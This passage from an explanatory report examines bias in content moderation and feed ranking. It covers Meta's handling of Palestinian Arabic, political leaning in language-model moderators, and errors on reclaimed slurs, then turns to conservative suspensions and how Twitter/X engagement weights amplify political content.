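A moderation model trained on little Palestinian Arabic has few examples of how people joke, argue or make threats in that dialect, which can raise both its false negative and false positive rates. It may miss a threat in local slang because no labelled post contained the phrase. It may also flag a harmless post because the words it shares with the training data appeared there mostly in rule-breaking posts, as happened with "gay" in Jigsaw's early model.

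Developers can partly offset the shortage by using one model for many languages. Meta told a United Nations working group that it uses some of these "language-agnostic" classifiers alongside its language-specific ones (*Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Such a model can apply patterns from a language with many labelled examples to one with few. This works when people express abuse in similar ways in both languages, but it is less reliable for slang, irony and political slogans.

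More data won't help if the labels are wrong. Internal documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 suggest that many Arabic labels were wrong. Facebook sent much of its Arabic moderation to reviewers in Morocco, and many of them falsely said they understood every dialect, according to Middle East Eye's *Facebook's Arabic language gaps leading to content suppression*. Hardly any knew the Iraqi dialect. According to one document, these reviewers should not have been handling posts from outside North Africa, but this was "commonplace". The Week (2021) quotes another document: "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic".

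The best-known figure from the leak is that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. It appears in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story about the documents. The figure describes human reviewers rather than a classifier, and it could mean either that they flagged 77% of the harmless posts they saw or that 77% of the posts they flagged were harmless.

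The two readings of the 77% figure differ greatly. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 harmless posts and 50 that break the rule on terrorism, and they flag 100 of the harmless posts and 30 of the others. Then 100 of their 130 flags, or 77%, are wrong, but their false positive rate is only 10%. A false positive rate of 77% would mean they flagged 770 of the 1,000 harmless posts. The figure seems more likely to be the share of flags that were wrong, since even a coin toss would flag only about half of the harmless posts.

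Even on that milder reading, the decisions would make very poor training data. The 130 flagged posts would include more than three harmless posts labelled as terrorist content for every correctly labelled one. The 20 violations that reviewers missed would train a model to accept similar posts.

A threshold chosen for one dialect can also be wrong for another. In this invented example, a model scores eight posts in a dialect it knows well and eight in one it knows badly:

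| | Scores of harmless posts | Scores of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|
| Well-covered dialect | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Poorly covered dialect | 0.20, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 |

A threshold of 0.70 produces no errors in the well-covered dialect. In the other dialect, it wrongly flags the harmless post at 0.75 and misses the rule-breaking posts at 0.55 and 0.65. Raising the threshold to 0.78 avoids flagging the harmless post but still misses both violations, while lowering it to 0.50 catches every violation but flags two harmless posts. When the scores of harmless and rule-breaking posts overlap like this, the platform can only trade one kind of error for the other until it has a better model. A separate threshold for the dialect would fix the problem if the model scored all its posts too high or all of them too low.

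These mechanisms fit what BSR found, but BSR did not show how much each contributed. It listed the classifiers' errors on Palestinian Arabic and the poor routing of posts as possible causes for Meta to investigate. It has published nothing on thresholds. Meta could test the label explanation by retraining the Arabic classifier on posts that Palestinian speakers had relabelled.

### What Meta changed

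Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, said it would study another six, and declined to fund research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. It said that publishing its response did not mean it accepted any of BSR's findings.

By then Meta had launched a Hebrew hostile speech classifier. It cautioned that classifiers are harder to keep accurate in less widely spoken languages, because training them takes large amounts of text. That may be why Hebrew had no such classifier in 2021, though neither Meta nor BSR gave this as the reason. Meta had also stopped letting outsourced workers add blocked keywords without approval from its own staff.

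Meta took longer to act on Arabic. BSR had recommended that it consider a "dialect-specific Arabic classifier", which could mean a moderation model trained for one dialect. Meta's reply instead described a classifier that recognises a post's dialect so that the system can send the post to a suitable reviewer. Meta (2023) marked the recommendation complete after deciding to add this dialect recognition. It had reviewed two years of data and concluded that routing by dialect would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise.

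The routing was still unfinished a year later, when Meta (2024) reported that it had sent Arabic posts to more suitable reviewers and added Hebrew-language moderators after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In an October 2024 letter to Meta, published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society groups complained that the company had done too little about the problems BSR identified.

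Meta launched the dialect routing in November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report. Meta (2025) says it expects fewer errors as a result, but gives no error rates from before or after the change. Routing helps with posts that reach a human reviewer, but it doesn't correct a classifier that removes posts automatically unless Meta retrains the classifier on the reviewers' better-informed decisions. Meta hasn't said in its updates whether it has done this.

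Meta says it has fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations, including four it followed before the review. It has dropped the plan to track hate speech by target, citing limited resources and other priorities. In 2021 Meta counted hate speech only by severity, so it could not tell BSR whether antisemitic posts had increased during the fighting. BSR also found that Meta lacked people who could read some of the smaller European languages in which such posts appeared. Without counts by target, Meta cannot easily tell whether its models miss more hatred of Jews in one language and more hatred of Arabs in another.

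Meta may not have measured the accuracy of its Hebrew enforcement well either. The internal documents that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes show no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta replied that it checks accuracy in several other ways, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

### Meta's move to newer AI systems

Before Meta's latest changes, automated systems already made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The share was 71% under the policy on dangerous organisations, which is at the centre of the Palestinian complaints, compared with 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. These figures include removals by software that matches copies of content Meta has removed before, so they overstate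 the role of learned models.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies and more on new AI tools. *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes these tools as built on large language models. By June, AI was doing about half of Meta's content review, and the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, 2026).

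According to Meta (2026), the old systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to regional slang and code words. A language model may well handle a dialect better than an older classifier, because it has learned from far more text than moderators could label. But Meta's older systems already covered Arabic in 2021, so covering a language is little evidence that a system moderates it accurately.

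Employees are less confident. Some told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts they should leave up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that some teams had lost a third or even half of their staff, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. These employees see only the problems that reach them, and their accounts include no error rates.

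Meta responded that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It did not break either figure down by language in its response. It had already given the same results to the Financial Times, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta's other published results from early tests are for particular problems, not particular languages. For example, a system for adult sexual solicitation found twice as many violations as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

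An average improvement of 13% is compatible with a serious decline in one language. Suppose Meta tests the system on 9,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Arabic, and human reviewers get 10% of each wrong:

| | Human mistakes | AI mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Arabic | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

These numbers are invented. The same average could equally result from the new systems improving most in Arabic, where the human reviewers may have been weakest.

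Meta's regular accuracy figures can also hide a high error rate in one language, because they are worldwide averages. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. If Arabic posts made up 5% of Facebook's removals and half of those removals were mistakes, the overall figure would still be 90% as long as about 92% of the other removals were correct. The next edition, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), states that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025, but not which languages it affected.

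A breakdown of errors by language would still depend on who decided what counted as a mistake. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it, and switches only if the system consistently beats current methods. For Palestinian or Iraqi Arabic, the comparison is useful only if the reviewers know the dialect.

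## Political leaning and reclaimed slurs in language models used as moderators

Moderation tools built on large language models, like Meta's new ones, learn from pretraining text as well as labelled posts. That text includes news articles and political arguments on forums. If it leans one way politically, the tool could lean the same way, even when every moderation label is fair.

Feng, Park and colleagues ran the clearest controlled test of this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued pretraining separate copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two openly available language models from 2019, on six collections of text of about the same size. Three collections held news articles, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The other three held Reddit posts, one each from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning forums. The researchers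 removed passages that a classifier had marked as potentially hateful, so any effect should come from ordinary political writing rather than from abuse.

### How the added text moved the models

The researchers measured each copy's leaning with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. The answers give a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa predicts missing words, so the researchers had it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 writes whole replies, so they used a second model to classify each reply as for or against the statement.

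Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but usually not far. For RoBERTa, the Reddit collections changed the social score by 1.60 points on average and the news collections by 0.64. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score much further, from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

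The compass test measures political leaning only roughly. Critics say its statements are vague and its scoring is unclear, and its topics come from Western politics. A model's answers to a questionnaire also don't necessarily predict how it will classify posts, which Feng and colleagues tested separately.

### From leaning to moderation

They made hate speech detectors from the original RoBERTa and the four copies with added left-leaning or right-leaning text. They trained all five on the same labelled posts with the same settings, so differences between the detectors should come from the added text.

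Overall, the five detectors were almost equally good. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and their accuracy on harmless posts, ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. The table gives the partisan copies' scores, out of 100, for each group that the hate speech targeted.

| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
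| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

On average, the left-leaning copies scored about 1.5 points higher on hate speech against Black people and 1.4 points higher on hate speech against LGBTQ+ people. The right-leaning copies scored about 0.9 points higher on hate speech against Christians and white people. Feng and colleagues say the right-leaning copies also tended to do better for men, but only the copy trained on news did. The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score for men of all four. The 3.2-point gap between these two copies is larger than any left-right gap in the table, so the kind of text mattered as well as its politics.

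Right-leaning Reddit text may have produced a generally weaker detector, since this copy had the lowest overall score. But general weakness doesn't explain why the same copy was the best of the four at handling hate speech against white people.

If the scores are the share of correct decisions, a gap of 1.5 points means 150 more mistakes in every 10,000 posts. The gap is much smaller than the dialect disparities in classifiers trained on labelled tweets. The scores don't separate missed abuse from harmless posts wrongly flagged.

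The researchers repeated the experiment with a dataset of true and false political news. The original model had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, the left-leaning copies 88.6% and 87.8%, and the right-leaning copies 86.5% and 86.0%. The left-leaning copies were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while the right-leaning copies did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning copies accepted a false item quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices, and both right-leaning copies accepted one quoting Donald Trump on crime.

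The results for individual outlets may be based on very few items. The left-news copy's score of 96.30 for National Review matches 26 correct answers out of 27, and its score of 82.35 for the Washington Times matches 14 out of 17. If so, one or two different answers would change a score by several points.

Feng and colleagues suggest combining detectors with different political leanings. Doing so raised balanced accuracy from an average of 88.6% to 90.2% on hate speech and from 87.2% to 90.9% on misinformation. But combining models often helps whatever their politics, and the researchers did not report results for a combination of detectors with the same leaning.

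The copies of RoBERTa differed only in the added text, so the experiment shows that this text caused the differences in their results. RoBERTa is very small and old by today's standards. Developers now pretrain models on far more varied text and then train them further on people's preferences, which could shrink a political leaning or add a new one. Outsiders can rarely retrain a current model to test this.

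### Moderators with a political persona

Changing the prompt is much easier than changing the pretraining text. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open language models each take the political compass test in the role of 200,000 personas (short descriptions of invented people). For each model, they then chose hundreds of personas with extreme results and had the model judge posts in those roles.

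The personas barely affected overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, classified 80.8% of posts correctly without a persona and 81.3% with one. The personas had a much larger effect on how the models classified 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The dataset labels all of these posts as hateful, so a perfect moderator would flag every one. The table shows the percentage that the two larger text models flagged.

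| Target | Llama-3.1-70B, left persona | Llama-3.1-70B, right persona | Qwen2.5-32B, left persona | Qwen2.5-32B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 37.3 |
| Communists | 68.8 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 39.0 |
| Democrats | 64.9 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| Conservatives | 53.9 | 61.6 | 43.4 | 50.9 |
| Republicans | 55.5 | 68.0 | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1 | 75.9 | 44.1 | 50.4 |

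These models flagged more attacks on a political side when given a persona from that side than when given one from the opposite side. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B instead flagged more attacks on every group when given a left-wing persona. Civelli and colleagues think the partisan effect may grow with model size, but three text models from two families are too few to establish that.

Across all 688 posts, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 62.8% with left-wing personas and 50.5% with right-wing ones. The gap is this large because most of the posts evidently attacked the left, so the averages don't show that right-wing personas are more lenient in general.

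Platforms have no obvious reason to give a moderator an extreme persona, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than those in ordinary use. But they show that a short description in the prompt can switch one model between the two sides' standards. All the political posts were hateful, so the test can't show how many harmless political posts each persona would flag.

Some researchers use milder personas to give machine annotators a wider range of views. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that demographic personas made models less confident in their hate speech ratings without bringing those ratings closer to people's.

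Whether an attack on Republicans or communists counts as hate speech depends on the label definition. The definition behind Hateful Memes, a widely used Facebook dataset, lists characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation but not political affiliation. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 of these memes in *Beyond Hate*, marking rude tone separately from intolerance, meaning content that attacks groups or pluralism. The original label largely missed intolerance of political groups. They found that 13% of the memes were rude but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. A model trained on a single "hateful" label gets no direct information about whether a meme is rude, intolerant or both.

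### Whether models apply the rule in the prompt

A platform with an LLM moderator can write into its policy whether attacks on political parties count, or whether people may quote a slur. This works only if the model applies that particular rule instead of a general idea of what is harmful. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this with three rules:

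- The appearance rule covers prominent offensive wording, but not mild, joking or quoted uses.
- The intention rule covers an author's own harmful attitude, but not quotation, criticism or neutral reporting.
- The demonstration rule covers usable instructions for causing harm.

A text can break one moderation rule without breaking another. For example, someone who asks how to get away with murder expresses a harmful intention but gives no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B flagged such a question under both the rule against expressing harmful intentions and the rule against giving instructions.

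The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four moderation datasets. No dataset had a separate label for each rule, so they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate every text on six features, then used fixed formulas to turn the ratings into labels. As a check, five people labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority vote matched the formulas' labels on 82% of texts for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

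On comments from online forums, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations of the appearance rule, but it flagged so many acceptable comments that its overall accuracy was only 63%. Under the intention rule, it caught only a third of the violations, but its overall accuracy was 91% because few comments broke that rule. Of these violations, Gemini caught a quarter, Qwen2.5-7B about half and Llama-3.1-70B 62%.

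Zhang and colleagues then looked at texts for which two rules give different answers, and counted a model as correct only if it gave the right answer under both. Tossing a coin for each rule would succeed 25% of the time, while a model that ignored the rules and gave the same answer twice would never succeed. In conversations between users and chatbots, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 17% of the texts for which the intention and demonstration rules differed, and Gemini on 7%. Both did much better on forum comments for which the appearance and intention rules differed, at 74% and 72%.

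The models failed to follow simplified rules, and the labels depend partly on another model's ratings. People also found the rules hard to apply. Pairs of human annotators agreed on only 70% of texts for appearance and 71% for intention. Still, a policy that protects quoted or reclaimed slurs requires a model to judge offensive wording by its purpose, and the best of the four models missed more than a third of violations of the intention rule in the forum comments.

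### The same slur from different speakers

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur aimed at them, using it as a sign of friendship or pride. The same sentence can be affectionate from one person and abusive from another, so a moderation model that receives only the text lacks information it needs. Perspective misclassified most of the reclaimed slurs in HateCheck.

Playful insults cause a similar problem. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) draw on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", a way of talking that helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. They argue that toxicity scores that ignore this function put at risk the speech of people moderation should protect.

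For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 people from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities annotated 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. Each annotator judged posts for a slur that their own community had reclaimed. They said whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the community and then assuming the author did not.

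The researchers also compared these answers with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For each post $i$, they took the share of annotators who wanted it reported, $h_i$, and Perspective's score, $s_i$, and averaged the distance between them over the $n$ posts:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |h_i - s_i|$$

In the table, agreement runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

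| Slur | Agreement, author in the group | Agreement, author outside it | Gap from Perspective, author in the group | Gap from Perspective, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Members of the same community often disagreed about which posts to report, even when they knew what to assume about the author. Some of the disagreement came from missing context. For example, one person took a joking tweet about lemonade as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. The agreement score of −0.06 for the n-word is harder to interpret. Such measures can fall to about zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every post, because the answers then vary too little to show agreement.

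Perspective scored every post with the n-word at 0.40 or higher. These scores were much closer to what annotators wanted for authors outside the community than for Black authors, so the classifier behaved roughly as if every author were an outsider, although it had no information about the authors. For the f-word, the assumed author made almost no difference to how closely the scores matched what annotators wanted. For the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to what annotators wanted for insiders.

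With only six to nine annotators per slur, one person's answer could change a post's share by more than ten percentage points. The researchers recruited through professional networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI, and do not claim that the annotators represent their communities. A larger sample could change the numbers but would not necessarily remove the disagreement, since annotators explained in interviews how their upbringing and experiences shaped their views of these words.

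### Testing Perspective's possible replacements

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same 300 posts to audit eight possible replacements for Perspective. Four were general language models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four were moderation systems, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI. They compared each system's answers with the annotators' majority view of whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory.

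The systems' agreement with the majority was between −0.10 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two of the systems beat that figure, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and had an accuracy of 37%. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, so it treated the social media posts as if they were requests.

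By most measures, all the systems did worst on the n-word and best on the b-word. Chance and Chang note that models handle reclaimed language least well where Black communities use it, and see this as consistent with wider social hierarchies. Unreliable labels could also explain the pattern. Annotators' agreement on whether a slur was reclaimed at all was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. No system could reliably match a majority vote among people who agreed no more often than chance, so the low scores for the n-word do not show how much of the error comes from the models.

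The annotators also answered a different question from the models, because they had to assume that the author belonged to the community and the basic prompt did not tell the models to do so. The longer prompt included this assumption and defined reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved with it, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. The audit did not test the definitions and the assumption about the author separately, so either could have contributed to the improvements.

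For Google's ShieldGemma, the audit used a shorter policy addition saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, the model may have distinguished the two slightly better, while missing more real abuse. Chance and Chang instead describe the fall as uniform and say it did not help the model distinguish them. The audit could not give Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard such an instruction because it had no way to change their policies through the prompt.

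### Giving the model the author's identity

Results are more encouraging when a model has information about who is speaking. Davidson (2026), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, tested models that accept images as well as text. He gave them a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts, systematically varying the slurs, the users' demographics and other features. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature affects the decision. Davidson compared the models' decisions with those of 1,854 people.

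Larger, more advanced models used context and came close to human judgement, but still had biases linked to demographics and particular words. In an earlier version of the research, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o used the race of a post's author when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs. Extra instructions made it more sensitive to context, and identity cues in both pictures and text helped it make finer distinctions.

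Davidson's results are compatible with the failures in the 300-post audit, because those posts had no profile picture, username or conversation attached for the models to use as context. The studies also judged success differently. Davidson's models came close to his participants' judgements, whereas Chance and Chang looked for agreement with members of the communities that had reclaimed the words.

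The author's identity also affects how to interpret a matched-pair test for reclaimed slurs. Auditors would normally report a disparity if a model gives the same words a lower score when the author is Black, but in this case many Black users may want that result. An auditor first has to decide when the moderation rule should take the author's identity into account.

Using identity this way would cause problems on a real platform. The platform would have to ask users for their race or sexuality, or guess it from pictures and profiles. If it guessed wrong, the model would remove an insider's joke or leave an outsider's abuse in place. People could also fake the cues. Some users might rather have a post wrongly removed now and then than have a platform record their sexuality.

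### Suspensions of conservative users

Reclaimed slurs concern the people moderation is supposed to protect. Conservatives in the United States complain instead that platforms punish them more because of their politics. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, JD Vance attributed such disparities to political bias.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as Biden supporters, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024), but they also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

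The researchers also used ratings from panels of ordinary people, balanced between the parties, in case fact-checkers lean left and rate conservative sites too harshly. The result held when they used the ratings of Republicans alone. They found similar differences in sharing in data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. In an earlier study, *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, fact-checkers' ratings and those of politically balanced panels also led to the same conclusion about which users shared lower-quality news.

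A neutral rule penalises the group that breaks it more often, and even a modest difference in behaviour can produce a large difference in suspensions. Suppose a platform suspends anyone who shares at least ten links to low-quality sites in a month. Users in one group share four such links on average and users in the other share five, with individual totals varying by chance around the average (a Poisson distribution). The share of a group that reaches ten links is

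$$P(N \ge 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

where $\lambda$ is the group's average. This gives 0.8% for the first group and 3.2% for the second. The second group shares only 25% more links but has about four times as many suspensions, because the rule affects only the users with the highest totals.

A biased rule could produce a similar gap. If both groups shared four links on average, but the platform suspended members of the first group at ten links and members of the second at eight, it would suspend 0.8% of the first group and 5.1% of the second. To separate the two explanations, auditors would need to compare users who shared similar numbers of links and find out why the platform suspended each one. Mosleh and colleagues therefore argue that different behaviour *could* lead to unequal enforcement under an unbiased policy, but they have not shown that Twitter's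 policy was unbiased.

The quality ratings apply to whole news sites, so a link to an accurate article on a poorly rated site counts as low quality. So does a link that a user posts to criticise an article from such a site.

Evidence about individual posts comes from Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections that appear only if people with different views find them helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the programme flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They rule out base rates as the explanation because Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. But if Republicans posted more per person, or if their posts got more attention from contributors, who choose which posts to check, they would collect more notes even at the same rate of error.

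These findings do not settle which behaviour a platform should punish. Under the definition of unintentional bias in BSR's review of Meta, an accurately enforced rule against misinformation could be biased against conservatives because it affects them more. Mosleh and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which unequal sanctions are not bias if they result from unequal behaviour under the same rule. A platform could accept their evidence and still decide that a warning is a fairer penalty than suspension for sharing a doubtful link.

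The Twitter data also can't show whether language models now treat conservative posts fairly. Feng's right-leaning and left-leaning detectors made different mistakes about the same news items, and a count of suspensions would not separate such mistakes from real differences in what people share.

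## Engagement as a training label in the Twitter and X feed

Suspensions affect few accounts, while a ranked feed affects the reach of everyone else's posts. Many Republicans believed that Twitter restricted their reach when Jack Dorsey ran it, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Critics of Elon Musk, who bought the company in October 2022, accuse him of boosting his own posts and those of people who share his views. Audits from before and after the sale found that the feed amplified the right more than the left, but the reasons are still disputed.

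### Whose habits the model learns

A ranking model trained on engagement labels learns mostly from the most active users. Suppose 900 light users see 20 posts a day each and like 2% of them, while 100 heavy users see 200 posts each and like 10%. The heavy users are 10% of the population but account for 53% of the posts shown and 85% of the likes. If the platform discards 90% of the examples in which a user didn't react to a post, much as LinkedIn does, the heavy users' share of the training examples rises from 53% to 64%.

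Personalisation corrects some of this. If a light user only ever likes posts about gardening, the model can learn to show that person gardening. But a light user leaves few examples, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from heavier users. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of Twitter's code, training data matters much more than the algorithm here. Two models trained on the same data by different methods will behave more alike than two trained on different data by the same method.

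Treating outrage as a sign of interest can also favour one political side. If conservative posts attract angry replies from liberals, a model that predicts replies will rank those posts highly for liberals, whether or not they want to see them.

### How much a reply counts

In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (13.5 against 0.5). Suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying. If a like counts as 1, the post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. A second post, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.85. The second post ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like or reply to it.

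According to Social Media Today, the highest positive weight in the 2023 list was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Such a reply counted as much as 150 likes, so the formula favoured authors who were likely to argue back.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the code X released in 2025 left out the real weights. X published weights again in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. A reply, now weighted at 5, is worth 10 likes, and sharing a post by copying its link is worth about 40. Social Media Today concludes that the formula now mainly rewards shares.

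If a reply counts for 10 likes, the two posts in the example score 0.15 and 0.34. The second post still ranks higher, as it would whenever a reply counted for more than 2.4 likes.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the 2026 code, points out that rare actions get larger weights partly to make up for their rarity. A large weight therefore doesn't mean that an action dominates the feed. Some weights are negative. A report has a weight of −234, so a predicted chance of about 1 in 1,560 that the viewer will report a post cancels out a 3% chance of a reply. This limits the reach of posts that viewers are likely to report, but many people argue with a post without reporting it.

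### Twitter's group without a ranked feed

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter.

For any set of tweets $T$, such as all those by one party's legislators, they compared how many people in each group saw at least one:

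$$\text{amplification}(T) = \frac{\text{share of the ranked group reached by } T}{\text{share of the chronological group reached by } T} - 1$$

An amplification of 0% means the tweets reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means they reached twice as large a share of the ranked group as of the other group.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, using data from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties. In six countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right significantly more than the largest one on the left, while in Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada (167% amplification for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the UK (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). Leaving out prime ministers and other senior officials did not change the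 pattern.

In countries where far-left or far-right parties held many seats, such as France, Germany and Spain, the feed generally amplified those parties less than moderate ones.

One result complicates the story. When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both findings can be true because a party's combined reach depends on how far its politicians' audiences overlap. In this invented example, each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles the audience of all four:

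| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Each politician's audience, chronological | 100 | 100 |
| Each politician's audience, ranked | 200 | 200 |
| Combined audience, chronological | 100 (the same people) | 200 (different people) |
| Combined audience, ranked | 400 (different people) | 400 (different people) |
| Party's amplification | 300% | 100% |

Party A gains more only because its politicians' audiences used to overlap. Part of the gap between real parties may have arisen this way, without the model favouring the typical politician on the right.

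The evidence on US news was weaker. Under the ratings of AllSides, a media-bias service, the feed amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. Under the ratings of Ad Fontes, another such service, amplification of the partisan left was unusually low, at 10.5%, and the other categories differed little. The two services mostly agree about right-leaning outlets but disagree about left-leaning ones, so the result depends on whose classification of left-leaning outlets is used.

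Random assignment did not fully isolate the two groups, because people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had found in ranked feeds and retweeted. Huszár and colleagues expect this made the measured differences too small, and they don't claim an unbiased estimate of the ranking's effect. Twitter had also used comparisons between the two groups to improve the ranked feed, so the system under study kept changing.

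### What users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 participants in the United States about posts in their feeds. They collected each participant's ranked and chronological feeds at the same time in February 2023.

The ranked feed had more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side than the chronological feed did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them, so for political posts at least, predicting what people would react to was a poor way to find what they wanted.

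About 77% of the participants leaned left, and a later analysis of the same data found that the ranked feed showed them more right-leaning accounts. Some of their dissatisfaction may therefore have been with the politics of the posts rather than the tone.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with. A platform that used these stated preferences as training labels would still be choosing which user tendencies to reinforce.

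### Switching the feed on and off

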